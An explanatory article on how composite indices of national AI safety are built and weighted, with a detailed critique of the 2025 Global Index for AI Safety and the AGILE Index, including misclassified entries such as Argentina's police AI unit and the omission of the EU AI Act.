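# Composite Indices of National AI Safety: Construction, Weights and Projection

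## What a composite index of national AI safety is and how it is calculated

A composite index of national AI safety gives each country a single score that combines many measurements of how it deals with the risks of artificial intelligence. Each measurement is called an indicator, such as whether the country has an AI law in force. Indicators on the same theme form a dimension, and the final score combines the dimensions. A broad index might have four dimensions: technical safety, governance, public trust and international cooperation. No established index uses exactly these four, though several partly cover them.

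Scores like this are common in other fields. The best known is probably the Human Development Index, which the United Nations has published since 1990 and which combines income, education and life expectancy. The Joint Research Centre, in *The big picture*, counts nearly 200 composite indices and similar tools on its own platform alone. (The Centre is the European Commission's in-house science service.)

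### Why anyone would score countries

One reason to compare countries on AI, according to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024), is that governments want to know which policies work and where to put their money. The tool, from Stanford University, ranks 36 countries mainly on how much AI research, investment and infrastructure they have, and safety is a small part of the ranking. In *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that somebody needs to track national rules and international frameworks systematically, given how many appeared in 2024.

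An offshoot of that project, the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), deals with safety specifically. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences writes in its introduction that the index should help countries see their own deficiencies and learn from one another, not sort them into leaders and laggards. But it lists 40 countries in order of score, from the United States down to Peru, and most readers will treat that list as a ranking. Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, think that global AI rankings already influence national AI strategies to some degree, and note that countries that feel disadvantaged have reason to dispute the weights.

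Statisticians have long disagreed about whether to combine indicators into a single score. The OECD and Joint Research Centre's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes two camps. One holds that a single score can capture something real, and that the press and politicians won't pay attention without one. The other would stop at a good set of indicators because it regards the weights used to combine them as arbitrary. The second camp prefers a scoreboard, which the Joint Research Centre (2023) defines as a collection of indicators on a common concept, with no single score. The case for a scoreboard looks fairly strong for AI safety, where there is no agreed way to weigh, say, a signed declaration against a well-tested model, though one number is easier to remember than forty indicators.

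### What the four dimensions stand for

Technical safety covers whether the AI systems built and used in a country resist failure and misuse, and how much work goes into making them do so. One indicator is the number of AI safety papers by the country's researchers, which the *Global Index for AI Safety* takes from a computer science bibliography. Governance covers laws, regulators and public institutions. An indicator here can be a yes-or-no question, such as whether the country has a national law relating to AI safety.

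Public trust is people's willingness to rely on AI and on those who oversee it. The natural indicator is the share of adults who say in surveys that they trust AI systems. Comparable surveys do not exist for every country, and Fattorini and colleagues instead use the volume and tone of media conversations about AI, which are easier to collect but reflect public opinion less directly. International cooperation is a country's participation in joint work on AI risk. One possible indicator is whether its government signed the Bletchley Declaration, issued at the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in November 2023.

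All four sample indicators are proxies. A country can publish a lot of safety research while its companies release unsafe products. High trust in unsafe systems is bad, so whoever builds the index has to decide whether a higher trust figure should always earn a higher score.

### From a concept to a common scale

The OECD handbook sets out ten steps, from defining the concept to presenting the results. Builders of AI indices use it. Fattorini and colleagues cite it as groundwork for their tool, and Campello and colleagues base a critique of another AI ranking, the Global AI Index, on three of its steps. The rest of this section covers the steps that determine a country's score.

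A composite index needs a clear definition of what it measures because, as the OECD puts it, "What is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". The OECD's handbook uses gross domestic product as its model of a well-founded total. GDP adds up very different goods and services, but economic theory supplies the weights, which are prices, and statisticians have spent half a century refining the method. AI safety has no comparable theory or established method. The OECD warns that indices in new policy areas may be very subjective for this reason, and asks their builders to be open about every choice. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* suggests that work on the concept and the indicators may take up to two thirds of the time needed to build an index.

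Ideally, the concept being measured determines which indicators an index includes, but in practice the available data often do. The Stanford tool's responsible AI dimension relies on conference papers, which Fattorini and colleagues concede do not fully represent the subject. They give the dimension a lower weight because the data are thin, so data availability determines how much responsible AI counts in the index.

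Country size can also skew an index if its indicators do not suit its purpose. A raw count of AI safety papers favours large countries, but it could be right for an index of countries' contributions to the world. An index of countries' own priorities could instead use the share of each country's AI papers that deal with safety, which does not favour large countries. The European Commission recommends dividing by population, GDP or another measure of size where countries differ a lot. It also recommends aiming for five to seven indicators per dimension, and at least three.

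Some countries will lack data for some indicators. The builder can drop those countries or estimate the missing values (imputation). The simplest estimate is the average of the countries that have data. More careful methods predict the value from the country's other indicators, or produce several plausible values to show how uncertain the estimate is.

Most of these methods assume that whether a value is missing doesn't depend on what the value is. The OECD gives the example of income surveys, where rich households are less likely to answer, so the average comes out too low. Data on trust in AI could easily be biased in a similar way if governments that expect unwelcome answers allow fewer surveys. No statistical test can detect this from the data alone. A presentation by the Joint Research Centre for the International Telecommunication Union gives the rule of thumb that imputation is often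 unreliable once more than a third of the data is missing.

**Normalise.** Papers, percentages and yes-or-no answers do not add up until they share a scale. The most common method is min-max scaling, which gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100:

score = 100 × (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Here x is the country's raw value. The main alternative is the z-score, which measures how far a country lies from the average, in units of the typical spread between countries:

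z = (x − average) / standard deviation

The choice of scaling method can greatly change a country's score. In the OECD's worked example, a technology index for 23 countries, average schooling ranges from 7.1 years in Singapore and Slovenia to 12 in the United States. Spain, with 7.3 years, scores 4 out of 100 under min-max scaling and has a z-score of −1.46. Dividing each country's figure by the leader's would give Spain 61 out of 100. Min-max scaling stretches the observed range to the full 100 points, even when the countries are close together.

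Min-max normalisation is also sensitive to extreme values. Suppose that one country publishes 10,000 safety papers, the next 1,000 and the lowest none. The second country gets 10 points out of 100, and all the countries below it score between 0 and 10. To reduce this effect, index builders cap extreme values before they normalise, or take logarithms. The z-score handles differences in spread better, but Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, point out that it works poorly on very skewed data and makes editions hard to compare if the average and the spread change from year to year. A country can then improve and still see its score fall, which makes scores harder to project.

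When a high figure is bad, as with the number of AI incidents, the builder has to reverse the scale. A yes-or-no indicator scores either 0 or 100.

### Weighting and adding up

Take two invented countries that have already been through these steps.

| | Technical safety | Governance | Public trust | International cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80 | 70 | 30 | 60 |
| Country B | 55 | 60 | 75 | 60 |

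The usual way to combine the four is the weighted arithmetic mean, in which each dimension's score (x) counts in proportion to its weight (w) and the weights add up to 1:

total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

With equal weights of 0.25, B leads by 62.5 to 60. A builder who thinks technical safety matters most and trust least might instead set the weights at 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, in the order of the table. A then leads by 68 to 59.5, though neither country's scores have changed. A is 25 points ahead on technical safety, 10 ahead on governance and 45 behind on trust. With equal weights, A gains 8.75 points on B from its two leads and loses 11.25 on trust. With the second set of weights, it gains 13 and loses only 4.5.

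A smaller change in the weights is enough to reverse the order. Under equal weighting, trust carries 25 per cent of the total. If that falls to about 21 per cent and the other three dimensions share the rest equally, the countries tie.

Builders can get their weights from experts, opinion polls or statistical models, among other sources, but the OECD treats all weights, including equal ones, as value judgements. If every indicator has the same weight, categories with more indicators count for more. For example, with ten indicators on governance and two on trust, governance counts five times as much as trust. Campello and colleagues also note that when two indicators rise and fall together, a weighted sum counts the same information twice.

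The nominal weight of a dimension is the share of the total that the index's designers assign to it. Its effective weight is how much it moves the final scores or ranks, which also depends on how widely countries differ on it. In the example, international cooperation has a nominal weight of 25 per cent but no effect on which country leads, because both countries score 60. Paruolo and colleagues warn that one of four equally weighted pillars may contribute almost nothing to an index if countries barely differ on it and it is unrelated to the other three.

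### Compensation

Country A's arithmetic total doesn't show that it scored only 30 on trust, because a high score on another dimension made up for it. This is called compensation. The weights determine how much a gain on one dimension can offset a loss on another. With equal weights, one extra point on technical safety makes up for one lost point on trust. With weights of 0.4 for technical safety and 0.1 for trust, it makes up for four. People who set such weights are usually thinking about how important each dimension is, and probably few of them have asked whether they would accept that trade.

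The geometric mean limits compensation by multiplying the scores where the arithmetic mean adds them:

total = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × x₃^w₃ × x₄^w₄

With equal weights, the geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, which gives A about 56.3 and B about 62.1. B scores almost the same as it did with the arithmetic mean because its four results are fairly even, while A loses nearly four points because of its weakest result. In a more extreme example from the OECD, a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 has the same arithmetic mean as one that scores 6 on everything, but its geometric mean is only 2.14.

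The aggregation rule also changes how much a government's score rises when it improves. Under the equally weighted arithmetic mean, raising either technical safety or trust by ten points adds 2.5 points to A's score. Under the geometric mean, the same increase adds about 4.2 points if it is in trust and about 1.7 if it is in technical safety, so a government that cared about its score would work on its weakest dimension.

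That seems closer to how safety works, since signing declarations does little about an untested model. But a geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, and min-max scaling gives the lowest country on each dimension a zero, so the builder has to start the scale slightly above zero. Unadjusted z-scores don't work either, because about half of them are negative. A high score on one dimension can also still partly offset a low score on another. If the builder wants to allow no such compensation, the OECD recommends comparing countries in pairs and counting the dimensions on which each is ahead. This ignores the size of the leads, so in this example A wins by two dimensions to one despite its serious weakness.

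### Testing the result

By this stage the builder has made a dozen choices that could reasonably have been different. The OECD asks for an uncertainty analysis, which repeats the calculation with different choices to see how far scores and ranks move, and a sensitivity analysis, which identifies the choices that caused the movement. The table below shows a small version for the two countries. Its last row supposes that A has no survey on trust and that the builder fills the gap with an average of 55.

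| Method | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 60.0 | 62.5 | B |
| Arithmetic mean, weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 68.0 | 59.5 | A |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 56.3 | 62.1 | B |
| Geometric mean, weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 65.8 | 59.3 | A |
| Count of dimensions ahead | 2 | 1 | A |
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights, A's trust score imputed | 66.3 | 62.5 | A |

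These two countries are too close to rank, and anyone publishing the index should say so. The European Commission recommends publishing scores and ranks with confidence intervals so that readers can see this. The last row is perhaps the most worrying, since A gains more than six points by not having surveyed its citizens.

The European Commission also suggests checking whether the total follows something else, and treats a correlation above 0.6 with population or GDP as a sign of possible bias. This check is relevant to the *Global Index for AI Safety*, which lists among its main findings that developed countries are generally better prepared. That may well be true, but the result could also come from indicators such as research papers and patents, which rich countries produce in quantity whatever they do about safety. Tests of this kind cover only the calculation. A stable index can still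 measure the wrong thing, and the OECD says that robustness alone does not make a composite sensible.

### Readiness, results and company grades

Most of the indicators so far measure readiness: whether a country has a law, an institute or a body of research, or has signed a declaration. They do not measure results, which would be the harm a country actually avoided, such as accidents that did not happen or attacks that failed. The OECD draws the same line between inputs and outputs, using innovation as its example. Research spending is an input and new products are an output, so an index of innovation performance should count only the products, or the products per unit of spending. The OECD considers that too many indices mix inputs with outputs.

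By that standard, an index of laws and institutes should be called an index of readiness. The *Global Index for AI Safety* uses the word "readiness", but one of its six pillars includes a count of AI incidents, with more incidents lowering a country's score, so the total also reflects some results. Incident counts are hard to interpret because a country that uses more AI, or reports its failures more openly, tends to record more of them. Prevented harm is even harder to observe. For this practical reason, indices rely largely on measures of readiness, and whether countries with high scores end up any safer remains an open question.

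Scores for countries are also easy to confuse with grades for companies. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, rates eight AI developers and no countries. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) lists the six areas that the index's expert panel assessed: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. All six concern what companies do or fail to do, so government actions do not count directly towards the grade. The institute wants the grades to put reputational pressure on companies.

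The *Global Index for AI Safety* uses the institute's company grades only in its pillar on existential risk. The grades that companies received for their existential safety strategies in the institute's 2024 edition make up 40 per cent of a country's score on that pillar. Google DeepMind's D counts towards the United Kingdom's score, although its parent company is American, and Zhipu AI's F counts towards China's. Most of the 40 countries have no company among those graded.

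## The Global Index for AI Safety of 2025

The *Global Index for AI Safety* comes closer than most indices to a national AI safety score. Yi Zeng's group in Beijing released the index, which covers 40 countries, on 7 February 2025. The United States leads with 76.0 points out of 100, ahead of the United Kingdom (74.6), China (72.7) and South Korea (70.3).

The scores drop from 40.2 points for the Netherlands, in 12th place, to 27.9 for Argentina, in 13th, and are closer together after that. The 28 countries from Argentina to Peru (15.8) span about 12 points, so neighbouring countries differ by less than half a point on average. Argentina and Brazil, for example, are seven places apart but differ by 1.9 points.

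Zeng denies wanting to sort countries into "paragons or laggards", and Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, similarly ask readers not to treat a later sample of countries as a "judgment or ranking". Whatever their motives, this is good advice for the lower 28 countries, because changing one input can move one of them by ten places or more.

### Six pillars and twelve items

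The index has six themes, which Zeng's group calls pillars. These contain twelve items in total, which the group calls dimensions, but they are closer to the indicators in other indices.

| Pillar | Items | Source | Broad dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | Cybersecurity status; AI safety incidents | Global Cybersecurity Index of the International Telecommunication Union; OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Technical safety |
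| National institutions | AI safety institutes, networks, laboratories or consortiums | Survey of public information | Governance |
| Governance instruments | Laws and regulations; technical and policy frameworks | Survey of public information | Governance |
| Research status | AI safety publications; AI safety patents | DBLP, a computer science bibliography; World Intellectual Property Organization | Technical safety |
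| International participation | Engagement by government; by industry; by academia and civil society | Count of ten activities | International cooperation |
| Existential safety preemption | Engagement by government; by industry | The group's own assessment of governments; company grades from the Future of Life Institute | Technical safety and governance |

The last column gives an approximate match to the four broad dimensions of AI safety. The index covers three of them but has no measure of public trust. Its item on academia and civil society records only whether a country's experts took part in international statements and meetings, not what the public thinks.

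The index converts incident and participation counts into scores using percentile-fit normalisation, a method from its parent project, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2024).

### Missing weights and a ceiling of 90

The *Global Index for AI Safety* has six pillars but publishes the weights within only one, existential safety, which concerns risks to humanity's survival. Government counts for 60 per cent of that pillar and industry for 40 per cent. The published method does not give the weights of the pillars themselves or of the items in the other five. It also does not state how many points a country gets for having a safety institute, or how a company's letter grade, such as a D, is converted to a number. Without these details, an outsider with the same data could not reproduce the totals.

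Every government scores zero on existential safety, because Zeng's group found that none had a strategic approach to the risk. That limits the total. Suppose that the six pillars count equally, and that a country has full marks on everything else, including perfect grades for its companies:

existential safety pillar = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40

total = (5 × 100 + 40) / 6 = 90

So no country could score above 90. If the pillar's share of the total weight were w instead, the highest possible score would be 100 − 60w.

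The highest total a country could reach in practice is lower still, because the best company grade in the data is a D+. On the usual American grading scale, an A is worth 4 points and a D+ is worth 1.3. If an A earned full marks, a D+ would earn 32.5 out of 100, which would add 13 points to the pillar and make the highest attainable total 85.5. On these assumptions, the American score of 76.0 is nearly nine tenths of what any country could have reached, although it looks like three quarters of the way to full preparedness.

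Equal weights are a guess, though they fit the American total fairly well. With equal weights, the United States would score 75 if it had full marks on institutions, instruments, research and participation, half marks on the governance environment and zero on existential safety. Other weights could produce a similar figure.

Including an item on which every country scores zero is defensible, even though the item has no effective weight, because it leaves room at the top of the scale for something that Zeng's group thinks governments ought to do. Under equal weights, the first government with a serious plan would gain up to 10 points. But the group does not describe what such a plan would have to contain, so governments cannot tell how to earn those points, and readers cannot judge whether zero is fair to countries that already test advanced models for catastrophic risks.

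### Stand-ins for technical safety

The index uses publications, patents, reported incidents and company grades instead of tests of AI systems, and each measure relates to safety in a different way.

The research pillar counts each country's papers on AI safety. Zeng's group searched the DBLP bibliography with keywords from the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of the field, and also used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, to decide which papers concerned AI safety. The resulting papers span 13 topics, including alignment (making systems pursue the goals people intend), privacy, bias and the security of physical infrastructure. China has 9,521 papers and the United States 9,319, together more than half of the total for the 40 countries. Germany is third with 1,816.

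Ranking countries by safety papers as a share of their AI papers gives a very different order from ranking them by the number of safety papers. Singapore has the highest share at 9.1 per cent, followed by Saudi Arabia at 8.3 and the United Arab Emirates at 7.7. Saudi Arabia has only 217 safety papers, so it would score well on share but poorly on count. The *Global Index for AI Safety* reports both figures but does not explain which one it scores.

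A count of papers measures contributions to knowledge that anyone can use. A method for making models harder to misuse protects people in Peru as much as people in the country where its inventors work, provided that the companies whose models Peruvians use adopt it. Counting papers toward national safety seems reasonable as a measure of capacity, because a country with many specialists can staff an institute and check companies' claims. But the count provides little evidence of whether the government or the companies make use of those specialists.

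Patents are probably a weaker proxy. The group searched for them with the keywords "AI Safety" and "AI Security", and the second phrase could also match a patent on an AI-equipped security camera. A patent also lets its owner exclude others from using an invention, which does not help a safety technique spread.

AI incidents lower a country's score. The index uses the OECD monitor's records from 2019 to October 2024, which are drawn from news coverage. A country with little AI, or little reporting on it, can therefore do well on this measure, and Peru probably does. Peru has no listed institution, law or framework and no graded company, and it joined none of the ten international activities. Its 15.8 points presumably come almost entirely from its cybersecurity rating, its incident record and a little research. Denmark gets 19.1 points in the same way.

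The group describes a low score on this pillar as a sign of greater "governance pressure". The pillar therefore measures how hard a country's task is, whereas the institutions and instruments pillars measure what the country has done about it. Adding the two kinds of score has the odd effect of letting a lack of reported problems compensate for a lack of preparation.

The cybersecurity item also overlaps with the instruments pillar. The Global Cybersecurity Index is itself a composite that rates national cybersecurity law, among other things, and most of the laws in the instruments pillar are cybersecurity laws. A country that passes one can therefore gain twice without doing anything specific to AI.

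### Company grades as a national measure

Company grades are the index's only evidence of how developers of advanced AI behave. The Future of Life Institute graded six companies from just three of the index's countries in 2024, and has updated its grades several times since. Fortune (2025) reported that every company in the Winter 2025 edition got a D or an F for existential safety. The Summer 2026 edition, which covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June, has similar results.

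| Company | Country | 2024 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | D+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | D− | D+ |
| Meta | United States | F | F |
| xAI | United States | F | F |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom | D | D |
| Zhipu AI, now Z.ai | China | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | not graded | F |
| DeepSeek | China | not graded | F |
| Mistral | France | not graded | F |

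Five of the original six companies have the same grade as in 2024, and OpenAI's has improved. The comparison is only approximate because the 2024 grades cover companies' existential safety strategies, while the 2026 grade also covers internal monitoring, technical research and support for outside researchers.

Because of that wider scope, a D+ does not imply an explicit safety strategy. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers in 2026 found that even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy" and placed them above the rest only for their research and their help to external researchers. If Zeng's group used the new grades in its strategic planning pillar, it would be rewarding research there, and some of the same papers could already count in the research pillar.

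A country with several companies also needs a rule for combining their grades, and the published method doesn't include one. If an A again counts as 100, the four American grades from 2024 average 12.5, below the British grade of 25. If each country instead receives its best company's grade, the American score rises to 32.5, above the British one. With equal pillars, switching between these rules would change the American total by 1.3 points, compared with the United States' lead of 1.4 points over the United Kingdom.

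It is harder to decide whether a company's grade should be attributed to its home country at all. One argument in favour is that governments have power over the companies on their territory. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, within days of its public release. The Future of Life Institute also thinks that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than safety leadership by the companies. To that extent, a Chinese company's grade contains information about China.

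The American results, by contrast, suggest that a company's management matters more than its nationality. Anthropic's overall score in Summer 2026 was 2.66 and xAI's was 0.65, though both are under the same federal government. That gap is nearly as wide as the one between Anthropic and Mistral, which scored 0.33, the lowest of all nine companies. Mistral's score is also hard to reconcile with the idea that grades reveal national policy, because the institute describes the European Union as a leader in AI safety regulation.

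A company's nationality is not always clear either. The *Global Index for AI Safety* credits Google DeepMind's grade to the United Kingdom but gives the country a cross for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of company pledges from the 2024 summit in Seoul that Google signed. The index apparently treats the same business as British in one pillar and American in another.

The 37 countries without a graded company raise a different problem. If they score zero for industry, then China, whose only graded company got an F, gets the same industry score as Peru, which has none. A country that builds powerful systems without a plan for controlling them surely poses more danger than one that builds none. If the index instead leaves the item out for those countries, hosting a badly run developer lowers a country's score, which makes more sense. But the pillar then consists only of the government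 item, and the 37 countries still score zero on it.

Which countries have a grade depends on which companies the Future of Life Institute selects for its own purposes. It selects them mainly by how capable their models are, and includes at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Zeng sits on the panel that awarded the Summer 2026 grades, so an updated national index would depend partly on its own director's judgement. Each grade is an average across reviewers, which limits any one person's influence.

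On balance, the grades would fit better in an index of each country's effect on worldwide risk. In an index of national readiness, they mostly show where a few companies have their headquarters.

### Argentina's safety institution

Zeng's group counts nine of the 40 countries as having a national AI safety institution. They are the top eight countries in the ranking and Argentina. Argentina's listed institution is the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security (UIAAS, from its Spanish initials), which the *Global Index for AI Safety* presents as an example of the "diverse approaches" that countries take to building a basis for AI safety research.

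The Argentine government's own documents describe something else. Patricia Bullrich, then the security minister, created the unit in July 2024 with the Ministerio de Seguridad's *Resolución 710/2024* (2024). Its mission is to prevent, detect, investigate and prosecute crime by means of artificial intelligence. The resolution lists eleven functions, which include:

- patrolling open social networks, websites and the dark web
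- analysing security camera footage in real time, with facial recognition, to find wanted people
- applying machine learning to past crime data to predict future crimes
- building profiles of suspects from large sets of data
- patrolling wide areas with drones
- analysing social media to foresee disturbances.

Another function, detecting cyberattacks before they happen, is the closest on the list to the usual work of an AI safety institute. None of the eleven functions involves testing AI models, researching how they fail or setting standards for them. The resolution cites the United States, China, the United Kingdom and others as models for using AI in policing and government. It states that the measure involves no budget spending. In La Nación's *Cómo funcionará la plataforma de ciberpatrullaje que anunció Patricia Bullrich* (2024), the unit's head, Santiago González Bellengeri, described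 it as a tool for improving procedures already under way.

The unit may be a safety concern. In August 2024 seven civil society organisations asked the ministry what external oversight the unit would have, in the *Solicitud de acceso a la información pública* (2024) of CELS, an Argentine human rights organisation. They also requested any studies of discriminatory bias and asked whether the ministry had considered the European Union's AI Act, which bans systems that predict, solely from profiling, whether a person will commit a crime.

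It is unclear whether the unit does much. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) recounts two later attempts to find out. In June 2025 the ministry replied that it was still drafting the unit's regulations, and in February 2026 it answered that four of the five federal security forces had "no active systems or records" relating to the unit. Amnesty International thinks the February answer does not dispel concerns about the unit's compliance with human rights standards. The directorate that houses the unit also took part in buying facial recognition software and tools for collecting data from social media and other open sources.

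Any explanation of how the unit came to be on the list is a guess. The Spanish word *seguridad* means both safety and security, as does the Chinese *anquan*, so a search for AI safety institutions in either language could easily turn up a police unit. The index cites an Argentine government news page whose web address translates as "new tools to fight cybercrime". Reading the page would probably have been enough to exclude the unit.

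The entry seems to account for much of Argentina's score. The country took part in none of the ten cooperation activities and has no listed law or framework and no graded company. If the six pillars count equally and the unit earned full marks on institutions, it accounts for 16.7 of Argentina's 27.9 points. Without it, Argentina would have 11.2 points and fall from 13th place to last. With half marks for the unit, Argentina would lose 8.3 points and be level with Colombia in 35th place.

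Some of the other entries are also rather insubstantial. France's is a framework agreement between two public bodies that aims to set up an AI evaluation programme, while Singapore designated an existing research centre as its institute. These entries at least concern AI safety, but a survey that records only whether an institution exists will miss large differences in staff, money and access to companies' models. It lists France's agreement alongside the British and American institutes, which had tested models before release.

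### Laws, and what EU members get credit for

Seventeen countries have at least one entry under governance instruments. Zeng's group acknowledges that most of the laws deal with cybersecurity and information security, and that laws specifically on AI safety are scarce. The US entry is a cybersecurity bill from the 2015–2016 Congress, and Saudi Arabia's is its Anti-Cyber Crime Law. The entries for Canada, South Korea and South Africa are listed as bills.

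The EU's AI Act, probably the best-known AI law in the world, is not in the list, although it entered into force in August 2024 and applies directly in every member state. Only three of the thirteen EU members in the index have any entry. Germany has an IT security law and an assessment catalogue, France has a self-assessment guide, and the Netherlands has an impact assessment. Thailand and Malaysia each have an entry for a cybersecurity act.

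The *Global Index for AI Safety* mentions the European Union's AI Office alongside the nine national institutions, but no member state has an entry for it. Belgium, which hosts the office in Brussels, ranks 39th. Seven of the bottom ten countries are EU members.

If the pillars count equally, laws make up half of the instruments pillar and the AI Act would earn full marks, counting the Act would add 8.3 points to the score of each of the twelve EU members without a listed law. France would pass Canada, and the Netherlands would pass Saudi Arabia. Italy, Spain, Ireland, Sweden, Portugal and Finland would pass Argentina, which would drop to 19th place even with its security unit.

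It would be more sensible to credit EU members for the AI Act and score their enforcement separately, since equal credit alone would hide differences in how well each one enforces it. Most of the act's obligations did not yet apply in February 2025, but the index awards credit for bills, so incomplete application can't be the reason for leaving the act out. An index of what national governments do on their own initiative might reasonably ignore EU law, but this one aims to assess how prepared each country is, and a Dane has the same legal protection against dangerous AI whether the law is Danish or European.

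The summary is also inconsistent with the list. The summary names nine countries as having both a law and a framework, including New Zealand but not Singapore. In the list, New Zealand has a framework but no law, while Singapore has both. The effect on scores is unknown. To the index's credit, its underlying entries are public, which makes such errors easier to find.

### Counting cooperation

For international participation, the *Global Index for AI Safety* counts how many of ten activities each country took part in. Five involve governments:

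- the Bletchley Declaration of 2023
- the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit of 2024
- the 2023 and 2024 declarations of REAIM, a series of summits on military AI
- the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in 2024.

The other five involve companies, academics and civil society. They are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety (an American non-profit), and three meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from China and the West.

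Each activity appears to carry equal weight, so attending a meeting counts as much as signing a declaration. The simple count hides large differences between countries.

| Country | Government activities (of 5) | Other activities (of 5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Canada | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| China | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| France | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Japan | 5 | 1 | 6 |
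| Germany | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Argentina | 0 | 0 | 0 |

China ranks above Japan because of the activities of its scientists and companies, although its government joined two of the five official activities and Japan's joined all five. The index counts three dialogues from one series as three acts of cooperation, which favors the few countries whose scientists attend them. This could be justified if contact between Chinese and Western scientists were the most valuable item on the list, but the index includes no such argument.

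Ten countries, including Russia, South Africa and Sweden, have a tick only for the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence signed by individual researchers and executives. Russia's tick probably means that somebody with a Russian affiliation signed it. It is not evidence of the Russian government's position.

EU members are at a disadvantage here too. The European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration in its own right and belongs to the network of institutes, but Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Poland, Portugal and Sweden have a cross for both.

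Events since February 2025 test whether the count captures anything lasting. The first was the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February, where about 60 countries, including China, France and Canada, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, the largest declaration so far. The United States and the United Kingdom, two of the three most cooperative countries by the count, refused to sign. If the statement had been included as an eleventh activity, Canada would have drawn level with the United States on ten, and the United Kingdom would have stayed on nine.

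This does not necessarily mean that the two governments had become less willing to cooperate on safety. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security, and critics thought it contained too little about safety. Refusing to sign a vague text may show that a government takes its signature seriously. In a count, such a refusal is scored the same as indifference, and a signature given out of politeness is scored the same as a sincere one.

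Three institutions also dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. In February the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the international network of AI safety institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

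A cumulative count doesn't reflect any of this. The United States keeps its tick for a meeting held in November 2024 whatever its government does next, and a country that withdrew from the network would keep its tick too. Because the raw count can never fall, it is a better record of past participation than of current cooperation. If the builders of the institutions pillar search by name, they could credit Argentina's police unit, which has *seguridad* in its title, and miss the American centre, which still tests advanced models.

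The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 and 29 countries joined in July 2026, raises a different difficulty. Joining a standing organisation is arguably a stronger commitment than signing a declaration, so a new edition of the index would have good reason to count membership. But governments now have to choose between forums led by rival powers, and their choices partly reflect alliances. An index that counted only the new organisation would therefore favour different countries from one that counted only the network of institutes. If it counted both, small countries that join everything would look more cooperative than large ones that do substantial work in one forum.

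The count leaves out what the participants did afterwards. Joint tests of models, shared incident reports or visits by one country's evaluators to another would be better evidence of cooperation than attendance, though they are harder to find in public sources and some are probably secret.

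## The AGILE Index: how scores depend on the group of countries and the edition

The AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index, or AGILE Index, is the parent project of the *Global Index for AI Safety* and comes from the same group in Beijing. It covers how countries govern AI in general, with safety as only one part. It has appeared twice, in February 2024 and July 2025. The builders changed the indicators, the data and the list of countries between editions, so the index is a good case for examining whether scores from different years can be compared.

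| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 14 | 40 |
| Pillars | 4 | 4 |
| Dimensions | 18 | 17 |
| Indicators | 39 | 43 |
| First place | United States | China |
| Second place | China | United States |

The first edition covered the G7, the five original BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The second added 26 more, including South Korea, Israel and Peru. There seems to be no 2026 edition. A July 2026 report from Fudan University still refers to the 2025 edition, which it likens to a diagnostic tool for the maturity of a country's governance. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) recommends such measures to build trust in AI by tracking its development, which only works if the scores can be followed over time.

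The AGILE Index has four pillars: AI development, the governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. Of the four broad dimensions of AI safety, it covers governance best. International cooperation is one of the index's own 17 dimensions, and public trust is one of four indicators within another of them. The index covers technical safety mainly by counting AI incidents and safety papers, and it includes no tests of AI systems.

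### Governance that matches development

Both editions rest on the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development". In the 2024 edition, Zeng and colleagues explain that too little governance lets AI harm society and too much stifles innovation. On this view, a few simple rules may be enough for a country with a small AI industry but not for a country with a huge one.

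The AGILE Index's total score adds AI development to the three governance pillars, so a country scores higher for having more AI whether or not its governance matches its level of development. Suppose one country has 90 points for development and 40 for governance instruments, and another has 40 and 90. If they are level on the other two pillars, they get the same total, although the principle that governance should match development implies that the first country has too few rules for its industry. A government could also raise its score by attracting data centres, which count towards development.

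The 2025 edition also sorts countries into four types, which follow the principle more closely. Zeng and colleagues call Ireland, Israel and New Zealand "Governance Shortfallers" because their AI development is ahead of their governance instruments. France, South Korea and Canada are "Governance Overachievers". Knowing that a country is a shortfaller is probably more useful to someone worried about safety than knowing its total score.

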